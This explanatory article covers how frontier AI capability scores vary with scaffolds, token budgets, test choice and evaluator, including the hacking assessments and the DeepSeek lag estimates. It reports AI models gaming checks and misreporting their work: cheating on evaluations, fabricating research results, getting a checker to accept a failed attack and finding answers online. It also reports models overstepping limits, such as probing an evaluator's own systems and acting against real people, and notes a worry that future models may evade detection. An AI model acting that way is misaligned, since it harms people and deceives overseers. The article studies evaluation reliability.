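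The behaviour also occurs outside tests. Transformer reports that OpenAI looked at real coding tasks from its own employees and found that in about 1 in 400, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results.

AISI's hacking scores remained valid because its staff read the transcripts of every evaluation it publishes. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no successful cheat has inflated a published result. But its cheating rates are lower bounds, since the language model that scanned the runs may have missed some cheating. Asking the models about their cheating was no substitute for these checks, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating.

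All three of METR's scoring rules count an undetected cheat as a success, because an evaluator can only discard a cheat or mark it as a failure after finding it. Even METR's lowest estimate could therefore be too high. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and said it might worry more about a future model that seemed better behaved, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

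Faulty tasks make the problem worse. AISI accidentally made one task impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a workaround, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert, and AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

### What METR has done since

METR has extended the time horizon and added other kinds of evidence. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.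 According to Faisal, the leading models' time horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

The update also has tasks that call for judgement, whose answers a program can't easily check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model on its way to automating AI research would need to be good at this sort of work, so the results are a check on the long horizons for coding. These tasks also give the model less to exploit, at least where a person reads the result. But human scorers are slow and can disagree, which adds a new source of uncertainty.

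METR has had trouble with another alternative, timing software developers with and without AI. By early 2026, some developers were refusing to take part or withholding the tasks they expected AI to speed up most. The raw results therefore probably understated how much AI sped up their work, and METR called the method unreliable.

In November METR also addressed the question behind OpenAI's Critical threshold more directly, by examining internal evidence at Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Newsroom America, METR concluded that the pace of progress may have doubled. A bug in a scoring program can't distort that kind of judgement, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found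 most informative. Fithian and ErnestScribbler could rework the time horizons because METR publishes the data and code for them, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can do the same with the evidence from Anthropic.

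## GPT-5's hacking ability under different agent software

In August 2025, three organisations assessed the hacking ability of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model. Each used its own tasks and agent software, whereas METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single set of runs. OpenAI reported that the model could not complete any of its simulated network attacks unaided. Eight days later, a security company announced that GPT-5 had doubled the performance of its automated hacking tool.

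### Three assessments in one month

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes five scenarios on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. In the hardest, the agent has to break into an online shop through a flaw in its database queries and move on to other machines. The agent worked on a Linux computer with standard hacking tools, and OpenAI gave it only a goal and a login key. The main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, failed all 30 attempts at every scenario. When OpenAI added a rough plan of attack, the model occasionally solved two of the easier scenarios. It did about as well as its predecessor, o3, on a set of over 100 public capture-the-flag puzzles. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5 models were below its High threshold for hacking.

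Irregular, then known as Pattern Labs, tested GPT-5 at OpenAI's request and found it better than o3. But it still failed all the hard challenges, and Irregular concluded that it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. In its own summary, Irregular describes moments when GPT-5 identified the right approach but didn't follow it, sometimes because it doubted the approach would work.

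The third assessment came from XBOW, which sells automated security testing. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) compares the company's agent running on GPT-5 with the same agent running on its previous best combination of models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

| | OpenAI | Irregular | XBOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5 simulated network attacks | 36 private challenges in network attack, finding and exploiting flaws, and evading detection | Internal benchmark and live websites |
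| Software | Command line with standard hacking tools | Setup designed to bring out the model's best | Team of specialised agents with custom tools and a central coordinator |
| Budget | 30 attempts per scenario | 50 turns per attempt, several attempts | Same time for both engines, much less than a full security test |
| Main measure | pass@12 without hints | Challenges solved | Benchmark pass rate and number of sites hacked |
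| Result | None solved | 17 of 18 easy, 8 of 14 medium, 0 of 4 hard | Pass rate up from 55% to 79%, nearly twice as many sites hacked |

XBOW has a commercial interest in claiming that its platform brings out abilities other testers miss. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison without access to the platform. De Moor and Ziegler do report one unflattering result, that GPT-5 sometimes got XBOW's checking software to accept an attack that hadn't worked.

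### Whether the three statements conflict

The "doubling" in XBOW's title is the effect of changing the model while keeping the platform the same. XBOW did not run GPT-5 by itself on the same targets, so its figures don't show how much the platform added. The doubling applies mainly to live websites. On the internal benchmark, the pass rate rose by a factor of 1.4, though failures fell by more than half, from 45% to 21%.

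De Moor and Ziegler say they don't dispute OpenAI's assessment. The two results are compatible because GPT-5 could be good at finding a flaw in a website but bad at working through a whole network.

Evaluators disagreed about whether GPT-5 was better at hacking than earlier models. OpenAI saw no improvement over o3, Irregular saw some, and XBOW found GPT-5 far ahead of every model it had tried. One possible explanation is that GPT-5 had new skills that only some software let it use. XBOW noticed that GPT-5 wrote long sequences of commands that explored a target and prepared the next step of the attack at the same time, which most other models did not attempt. Testing this explanation would require running both o3 and GPT-5 in both OpenAI's and XBOW's software on the same tasks, which none of the three evaluators did.

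OpenAI's own results suggest that its setup limited GPT-5's performance. A smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, solved one of the range scenarios twice in 30 attempts. With hints it solved that scenario consistently, and it was the first OpenAI model to solve the online shop. OpenAI thought the smaller model probably did better because the full model usually stopped sooner. If so, the full model's score of zero reflects how long it kept working as well as what it was able to do.

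Zero successes in 30 attempts also could not exclude a pass@12 as high as 70% on any one scenario. A model with a success rate of 9.5% would have that pass@12 (1 − 0.905^12 = 0.70), and it would still fail 30 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.905^30 = 0.05). A few weeks earlier, another OpenAI model, ChatGPT agent, had failed one scenario in all 16 attempts, and solved it once when OpenAI ran 30 attempts.

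OpenAI acknowledged that its puzzle scores were probably lower bounds, because better software could raise them substantially. A model's lower bound can be below a threshold even if its true ability is above it, so OpenAI's verdict also depended on a judgement that nobody would soon get much better results from GPT-5. XBOW's results make that judgement less secure, though they don't prove that the model had reached the High threshold.

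### How software raises a score

Suppose an attack takes 20 steps in a row, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It completes the attack with probability 0.9^20, or 12%. Now the software shows the model the result of each step and lets it retry once if the step failed. Each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1², or 99%, and the whole attack with probability 0.99^20, or 82%. The model is exactly the same. A weaker model that gets each step right half the time gains very little in absolute terms, because its chance of completing the attack rises from about one in a million to 0.3%. (The sums assume that the model notices its failures and that a failed step does no lasting damage, while on a defended network it might set off an alarm.)

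Software can also make each step easier. Human testers use web browsers and other graphical programs that are hard for language models to operate, so XBOW built replacements designed for the models. Its coordinator keeps track of what the agents have learned about a target and sends them to examine it in different ways.

A retest of one of Meta's hacking evaluations shows how large the effect can be. In 2024 Meta gave models the source code of small programs with memory flaws and asked for an input that would exploit them. The model had to reply with the answer alone, without any written reasoning, and could not run the program. Meta found that no model did very well, and concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt hacking in their present state. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought this made the tasks unrealistically hard. They built software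 called Naptime that let a model reason at length, browse the code, run Python, use a debugger and check whether its attack had worked. These are the scores on Meta's "buffer overflow" tasks, where 1.00 is perfect:

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
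| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The jump from 5% to 100% that people often cite for this result reflects a change in both the software and the number of attempts. The 5% is Meta's own figure for GPT-4 Turbo with one attempt, and the model reached 100% in Naptime with ten. In the table, which separates the two changes, twenty attempts with Meta's prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only to 0.20, while Naptime raised it to 0.71 in a single attempt.

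On a second group of Meta's tasks, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76. Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of these tasks had an unintended easy solution. After they removed it, the model's best score was 0.55. They thought models still needed to improve substantially before they could make much difference to a security researcher's daily work. Meta may well have been right that the models of the time were not dangerous, but its scores were poor evidence of that.

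The same thing has happened with tests of AI research ability. METR scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51 on part of RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that METR created. Anthropic, which developed the model, later scored it at 0.21 on the same part and scored the next version, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. The gap between the two evaluators' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the improvement Anthropic measured from one version to the next. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

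### Larger budgets in 2026

These older cases changed several things at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of larger computing budgets while keeping AISI's agent software simple and the same for every model. It covered six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including GPT-5, on five tests outside hacking, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. The software summarised earlier work when the model's working memory filled up, and let the model submit new answers after a first try. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in five of those runs it was told whether each answer was correct.

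The benefit of a larger token budget varied widely between tests. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though the team used only 12 of them. Raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test that evaluators already ran with large budgets.

The team reused AISI's results on 71 capture-the-flag hacking tasks, which allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving at that limit. On AISI's simulated corporate network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one. According to The Decoder, models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when given more than 10 million tokens.

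Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, had found no plateau at all among seven earlier models on that network and a simulated industrial control system. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computing budget, roughly

score = a + b log₁₀(tokens)

With this relationship, each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of points, b. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raises the score as much as going from 1 million to 10 million, but costs ten times as much. An evaluator can always raise the score a little by using more tokens, so they have to decide how much a plausible attacker would spend.

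Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, mostly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. Testing with a small fixed budget therefore understates the ability of newer models more than that of older ones, and makes progress look slower than it is. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a wide range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget.

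An equal number of tokens doesn't guarantee equal conditions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the model was told whether it had been right, but 9 points when it wasn't told. The model received this feedback in all the hacking runs. That seems reasonable for hacking, since an intruder usually knows whether a break-in has worked, but someone following a model's laboratory instructions may not know for weeks whether they worked. How the tokens are divided also matters. On the same exam, ten short attempts gave an average score of 61%, compared with 42% for one long attempt with the same total budget. On FrontierMath the difference was only 3 points, and three of the newest models did worse with the short attempts.

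### Stronger models can depend on software too

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested a preregistered prediction that better models need less help from their agent software, or scaffold. If so, the choice of scaffold would matter less each year. GAIA is a set of everyday assistant tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. Starace ran five models on 139 GAIA questions at two difficulty levels, with three attempts per question and three kinds of scaffold. ReAct, the standard scaffold, has the model alternate between thinking and acting. Another has the model take turns as planner, actor and reviewer, and the third has it write a full plan before it starts.

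At the easier level, the prediction held for Anthropic's models. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 percentage points for Haiku, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest. At the harder level, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, so the strongest model depended on the scaffold as much as the weakest did. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% at this level with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and reviewer.

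The 28-point gap leaves out runs that crashed because of a fault in Anthropic's service, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a full web browser where they had a search tool, so the tools may account for part of the difference. The comparison is cleaner for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which scored 86% when it planned first and 75% with the planner, actor and reviewer, because those two scaffolds had the same tools. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, and turning it on might change the gaps.

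GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points across scaffolds at the harder level. Even that gap may be partly luck, since chance alone can separate the best and worst of three scores. So some strong models depend heavily on their scaffold and others hardly at all, and an evaluator can't tell which is true of a new model without trying more than one scaffold. GAIA doesn't involve hacking, so these gaps may be larger or smaller on hacking tests.

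### Whether a high score belongs to the model

XBOW's engineers built their own knowledge of hacking into the platform, so tests run on it may measure XBOW's software instead of the model.

A simple way to check how much the model contributes to a score is to keep the software and replace the model. In Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 in one attempt and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.04 with the same debugger and code browser. If the software were responsible for the high score, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have scored much higher. XBOW's comparison also shows the model's contribution, because a new model raised the pass rate of an existing platform by 24 points. An evaluator who publishes a high score could include the result for an old, weak model in the same setup. This would take little effort and answer much of the objection that the software produced the score.

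The objection also assumes that only the model matters, but an attacker will use software too. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that completing a task proves a system can do at least that much. For a model in a scaffold, the proof applies to the two together, and its relevance depends on who else could build or buy that scaffold. Almost any criminal group could get a debugger and a few hundred lines of code, while a platform like XBOW's is harder to reproduce.

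The objection holds for help that gives away part of the solution. When OpenAI supplied a plan of attack, it did some of the work the test was meant to measure, and it sensibly reported those results separately. Other cases are less clear. Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to their prompt telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. The sentence contains no technical help, and a real attacker would give the same instruction, so the higher score seems the better guide to misuse.

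The objection is stronger when the purpose is to rank models, because the difference between two developers' scores may come entirely from their scaffolds.

### Scores from before and after a change in the rules

Evaluators also change their own tests, which makes their results harder to compare over time. GPT-5 solved 8 of Irregular's 18 medium and hard challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the newer model solved all 22. The set had changed, and by then Irregular had been testing models with a limit of 1,000 turns instead of 50, according to *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of its work with AISI. Most of the improvement probably came from better models, but it isn't possible to tell how much from these figures. On its newest benchmark, which uses real software and devices, Irregular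 reports the success rate of whichever scaffold did best. This is a suitable way to measure the most a model can do, but the figure will tend to rise as Irregular tries more scaffolds.

AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens keeps its results comparable. ITPro reports that the cap is also needed to measure the best models, which otherwise succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

A larger change came in autumn 2026. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It had given the agents internet access because an attacker would have it. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October it announced that it was resuming most of its evaluations, after tightening control of internet access, starting to monitor runs as they happen, and reassessing the design of the tests (AISI, *Building a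 more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

These changes could move scores in either direction. An agent with restricted access may be unable to look up a recent exploit or download a tool, which would lower its score and make the test less like a real attack. But it also has fewer chances to find a published solution, which AISI counts as cheating. On a task that needs nothing from outside, the score might not change. No single correction would suit every test, so AISI's scores from before and after the change shouldn't be plotted on one trend line without further evidence.

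In December AISI published results for Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, which has stronger defences than the earlier corporate network and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards off, the two Astra models broke in on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The newer models are clearly much better at this kind of attack, though the exact size of the advance is less certain. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error had given it a head start. Comparing these results with scores on the earlier network can't measure the improvement since spring either, because the network changed as well as the models.

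Climate scientists estimated the offset between two satellites' measurements by comparing them over the period when both were operating. AISI could similarly estimate how its new rules affect scores by running several older models under them, on tasks those models had already attempted under the old rules. It would need more than one model because a strong agent may make better use of the internet than a weak one, and it would have to run the tests before developers withdraw the older models.

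## Whether DeepSeek V4 Pro was two or eight months behind

In April 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released V4 Pro as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published an evaluation on 1 May with two estimates of how far V4 Pro trailed the best American models. Based on DeepSeek's published results, CAISI (2026) judged it about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's own tests, some of them non-public, it was about as capable as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

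DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says the model's reasoning trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". In the company's internal tests of agent work, V4 Pro came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was then five months old. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* took the report as an admission that DeepSeek was about half a year behind. The two-month figure is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's table of scores, not DeepSeek's own claim, so the real disagreement is smaller than the gap between two and eight months.

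### CAISI's nine tests

CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains. These are the results outside hacking, as percentages:

| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| | PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; non-public) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
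| | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level questions) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (few outsiders have seen the tasks) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 |

The fifth domain, hacking, is the most directly relevant to danger. CAISI used CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles. V4 Pro scored 32%, Opus 4.6 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. V4 Pro's score is less certain than the others because CAISI ran the model on only some of the puzzles and estimated its results on the rest. DeepSeek's comparison with other companies' models included no hacking tests, so the two-month figure doesn't apply to hacking.

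Britain's institute, AISI, tested V4 Pro's hacking separately and published the results in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The model did about as well as Opus 4.5 on 70 short tasks, which puts it five months behind. On a simulated corporate network, it didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best hacking model even at release. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks. But both institutes' results imply a lag in hacking of well over two months.

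AISI cares about the lag because it shows how long defenders have to prepare. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it, monitor its use or stop anyone from removing its safeguards.

### How item response theory works

CAISI used item response theory, a method from research on exams, to combine its results. If two students take different exams, their scores are hard to compare, because 60% on a hard exam may be better than 80% on an easy one. AI evaluators have the same problem because they keep replacing old tests with harder ones. Item response theory estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, using a table of who answered which questions correctly.

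CAISI used the simplest version, in which a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This is the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons, except that a task's difficulty comes from the models' own results instead of human times. The formula can also be written as

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

so the log-odds of success are simply ability minus difficulty.

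Suppose model A solves 80% of the tasks on an easy test and 50% on a hard one, while model B solves 50% and 20%. The log-odds of 80%, 50% and 20% are 1.39, 0 and −1.39. A's log-odds are 1.39 higher than B's on both tests, and both models' log-odds are 1.39 lower on the hard test than on the easy one. Only differences matter, so B's ability can be set to 0. That gives the easy test a difficulty of 0, the hard test a difficulty of 1.39, and A an ability of 1.39.

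Model C takes only the hard test and solves 80% of it. Its ability must be 1.39 above that test's difficulty, which puts its ability at about 2.77. The formula predicts that C would solve 94% of the easy test, which it never took. CAISI filled in V4 Pro's missing hacking results with this kind of prediction.

Real results are never that neat, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the whole table of successes and failures most likely. CAISI's table covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, as well as the benchmarks within each domain. It had many more tasks than models, whereas a school exam usually has many more students than questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) cautions that AI benchmark data often differ from the kind of data these methods usually handle.

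### From ability to months

CAISI reports ability in points, like chess ratings. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28, Opus 4.6 999 ± 27 and GPT-5.5 1,260 ± 28. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore have a 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

CAISI estimated the lag in months by plotting each model's ability against its release date and fitting a straight line for each country to the models that led it when they came out. The lag is the time between when the American line reaches a given ability and when the Chinese line does. The earlier American model closest in ability to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was eight months old, so a direct comparison of models gave about the same lag.

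A rough calculation shows how much the choice of tests could change the estimated lag. GPT-5.5 was new when CAISI tested V4 Pro and was 460 points ahead of it. If those 460 points correspond to eight months, American models were gaining about 58 points a month. At that rate, the published margin of error of 28 points on V4 Pro's ability changes the lag by only about half a month either way. But if different tests moved the ability estimate by 150 points, the lag would change by more than two and a half months, and the published margin doesn't account for the choice of tests.

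### Correct scores that give different answers

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, part of a newsletter on open models, Brand and Lambert (2026) argue that three of the nine tests explain V4 Pro's low rating: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

Simple averages support them. When each domain counts equally, and each test counts equally within its domain, V4 Pro averages 63%, Opus 4.6 averages 71% and GPT-5.5 averages 83%. Removing those three tests, with the other scores unchanged, raises the averages to 84%, 85% and 89%, respectively. That puts V4 Pro almost level with Opus 4.6, which is consistent with what CAISI saw in DeepSeek's results.

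But leaving out the three tests tends to make the gap look smaller, because most of the remaining tests are close to saturation and would make almost any two good models look equal. The three that Brand and Lambert single out also have the most room for a better model to show its lead.

A single ability score also works poorly for a model that is good at some things and bad at others. CAISI had earlier measured GPT-5 at 87% on GPQA, 63% on SWE-Bench Verified and 92% on both SMT and OTIS-AIME. V4 Pro beat it on all four, so it could only match GPT-5 overall by doing worse on something else. CAISI's formula cannot represent this, because it assumes that a more capable model has a better chance on every task. It treats V4 Pro's strength in mathematics and weakness in hacking as luck, and the margin of 28 points rests on the same assumption.

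Epoch AI also uses item response theory but with a different set of benchmarks. It reports that the best open-weight models were four months behind on its index, on average, between January and May 2026.

| Estimate | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's results | DeepSeek's selection | 2 |
| DeepSeek's own | Reasoning | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI, for leading open-weight models | Many benchmarks combined | 4 |
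| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | Simulated corporate network | over 7 |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five domains | 8 |

### Did DeepSeek choose flattering tests?

DeepSeek could choose which results to publish, and it reported scores for only two of CAISI's nine tests, GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified. If it had left out tests mainly because V4 Pro did badly on them, the model should have done badly on most of the other seven, but it beat Opus 4.6 on four and clearly lost on three. DeepSeek also published some unflattering results, such as 37.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4%.

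CAISI says it committed to its test suite in advance, which protects against cherry-picking. But in its chart comparing the two sets of results, the only CAISI results shown are from tests on which V4 Pro lagged. The chart leaves out mathematics, where V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6.

### Training on public tests

DeepSeek's training could also have inflated the model's scores on public tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The test questions can get into the training data, or the developer can train on similar tasks until the model is much better at the test than at the skill it is meant to measure.

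The best evidence for this explanation comes from *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. V4 Pro's low scores on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 fit this pattern. But the public and private benchmarks also test different skills. All three tests of abstract reasoning in the analysis were private, so open models could simply be worse at abstract reasoning.

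Other evidence doesn't fit so well. V4 Pro did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond even though that benchmark is public. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. OpenAI's models scored 8.4 percentage points higher on the public tasks than on the private ones, Anthropic's scored 4.8 points higher, and open models only 3.8. DeepSeek reported its score on the public tasks, where V4 Pro almost tied with Opus 4.6. If V4 Pro behaves like the other open models, the public tasks inflate its score less than its American rivals' scores. *GIM* (2026) found that 47 model configurations ranked almost identically on its public and private questions, although the benchmark is new and its questions have had little time to leak.

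*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked directly for leaked questions. The researchers gave models a test question and let them keep writing after the answer. Some models then reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with the correct answers. The base version of V4 Flash, V4 Pro's smaller sibling, reproduced 9% of one programming test and none of the GPQA questions. Counting every leaked question as wrong lowered its average score by 1.5 points, compared with 16.6 points for a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

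Its successor, V4.1 Flash, looks worse. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% on DeepSWE, a set of software tasks. The outside researchers got a similar 75.8% on 89 of the tasks, but the model scored only 62.5% when those tasks had slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek's figure was accurate for the original tasks but overstated how well the model would do on similar ones. The comparison didn't include V4 Pro. It also included no American model, so it can't show whether Chinese models lose more from such changes.

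A better test would use a private set of tasks that match the public ones in difficulty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the inflation of a model m's score as

gap(m) = score(m, public) − score(m, matched control)

Evaluators would need to know the gap between public and private test scores, on tests of equal difficulty, for both V4 Pro and its American rivals. If the gap were 10 points for both V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, training on public tests could not explain why the ranking changed. PortBench is private but has no public counterpart of equal difficulty, so evaluators can't tell whether V4 Pro scored low there from a lack of exposure or a lack of skill.

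### Serving and settings

CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check for faults, it repeated DeepSeek's GPQA test and got 90%, close to the 90.1% DeepSeek had reported. A seriously damaged copy of the model would probably have scored lower. But GPQA is a multiple-choice test, and a model can do well on it even if something goes wrong when it uses tools for an hour.

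On SWE-Bench Verified, which does require tools, V4 Pro scored 80.6% in DeepSeek's tests and 74% in CAISI's, while Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and 79%. So the two models were practically tied in DeepSeek's results and 5 points apart in CAISI's. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, agent software and token budget. These seem to have lowered V4 Pro's score more than Opus 4.6's, although the standard error of V4 Pro's score was 2.8 points, so some of the difference may be chance.

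Brand and Lambert think CAISI's agent software was too simple for any model to perform its best. Developers now train models to work inside particular coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Brand and Lambert would test each model in its preferred software, with prompts that suit it. This is a fair criticism of CAISI's scores as estimates of what the models can do, but it doesn't show that V4 Pro would catch up, because better software could help the American models just as much. DeepSeek's own tests of coding agents also used a minimal setup, with a command line and a tool for editing files. Brand and Lambert also disagree about the size of the gap, and Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

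They also note that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the official leaderboard. That probably made little difference to the ranking. According to a commenter on the LessWrong analysis, the official scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are both about 6 points higher than CAISI's, so the American models lost points as well.

AISI's hacking results provide some evidence about the effect of token budgets. When AISI raised its usual limit from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, V4 Pro still matched the same older model. AISI did not try to optimise its setup for open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

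### How often developers' scores fail to replicate

Epoch AI compared published GPQA-Diamond scores with its own for eight models from different companies. For each model it calculated

z = (published score − Epoch's score) / Epoch's standard error

A gap counts as larger than chance would normally produce if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The eight z values ranged from −1, for a model from the French company Mistral, to 1, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose published score was 2.8 points higher than Epoch's. Mistral's published score came from a third party that the company endorsed. An earlier DeepSeek model, R1, had a published score of 71.5%, and Epoch measured 71.7%.

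This is good evidence against large exaggerations on GPQA, but the test would miss small ones. Epoch's standard errors are between 2 and 3.2 points, so a gap had to reach about 4 to 6 points to count. Of the seven scores that developers reported, six were higher than Epoch's, by 1.4 points on average. That could easily be luck, or developers may have a slight tendency to publish the better of several runs. GPQA also leaves evaluators few choices. V4 Pro's scores replicated on GPQA but fell by almost 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, where the agent software and budget matter much more.

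A larger gap caused a dispute in 2025. OpenAI had announced in December 2024 that its o3 model solved over 25% of Epoch's FrontierMath problems, when no other model had solved more than about 2%. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released and got about 10%. Some people accused OpenAI of misleading the public. Epoch suggested more ordinary explanations, including that OpenAI had used more computing power, better software around the model or a different selection of problems. OpenAI said it had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. The two scores probably came from different models tested under different conditions, but most readers of the announcement would have expected the released version to score 25%.

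The dispute was worse because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, which Epoch had not made clear at first. *How far behind are open models* still treats that access as a possible bias in favour of closed models.

### A US agency testing a Chinese model

CAISI's duty to track international competition gives it an interest in how Chinese models score. The agency built both PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and outsiders can't repeat the PortBench result because the tasks are secret. A critic could reasonably say that an American agency relied partly on this secret test to find American models far ahead. Any bias could be unintentional, because engineers who work mostly with American models may write tasks and agent software that suit those models.

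However, it isn't obvious which result the agency would prefer, since a large lag makes American companies look good and a small one makes Chinese competition look more urgent. CAISI has also published findings that embarrass American companies. When it looked for cheating on Cybench, it reported that GPT-5 had found answers online three times and o3 once, and that none of the Chinese models it examined had done so. In its report on V4 Pro, CAISI described the model as the most capable from China to date and as cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven tests.

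AISI's results are the best outside check on the hacking score because AISI wrote its own tasks. The results support a lag of at least five months. But Britain and the United States are close allies and their institutes work together, so the institutes may share some blind spots. A Chinese or neutral institute with its own private tests would provide a stronger check. The detailed description of PortBench that CAISI promised in May would also provide one, if CAISI can still publish it under its current limits.

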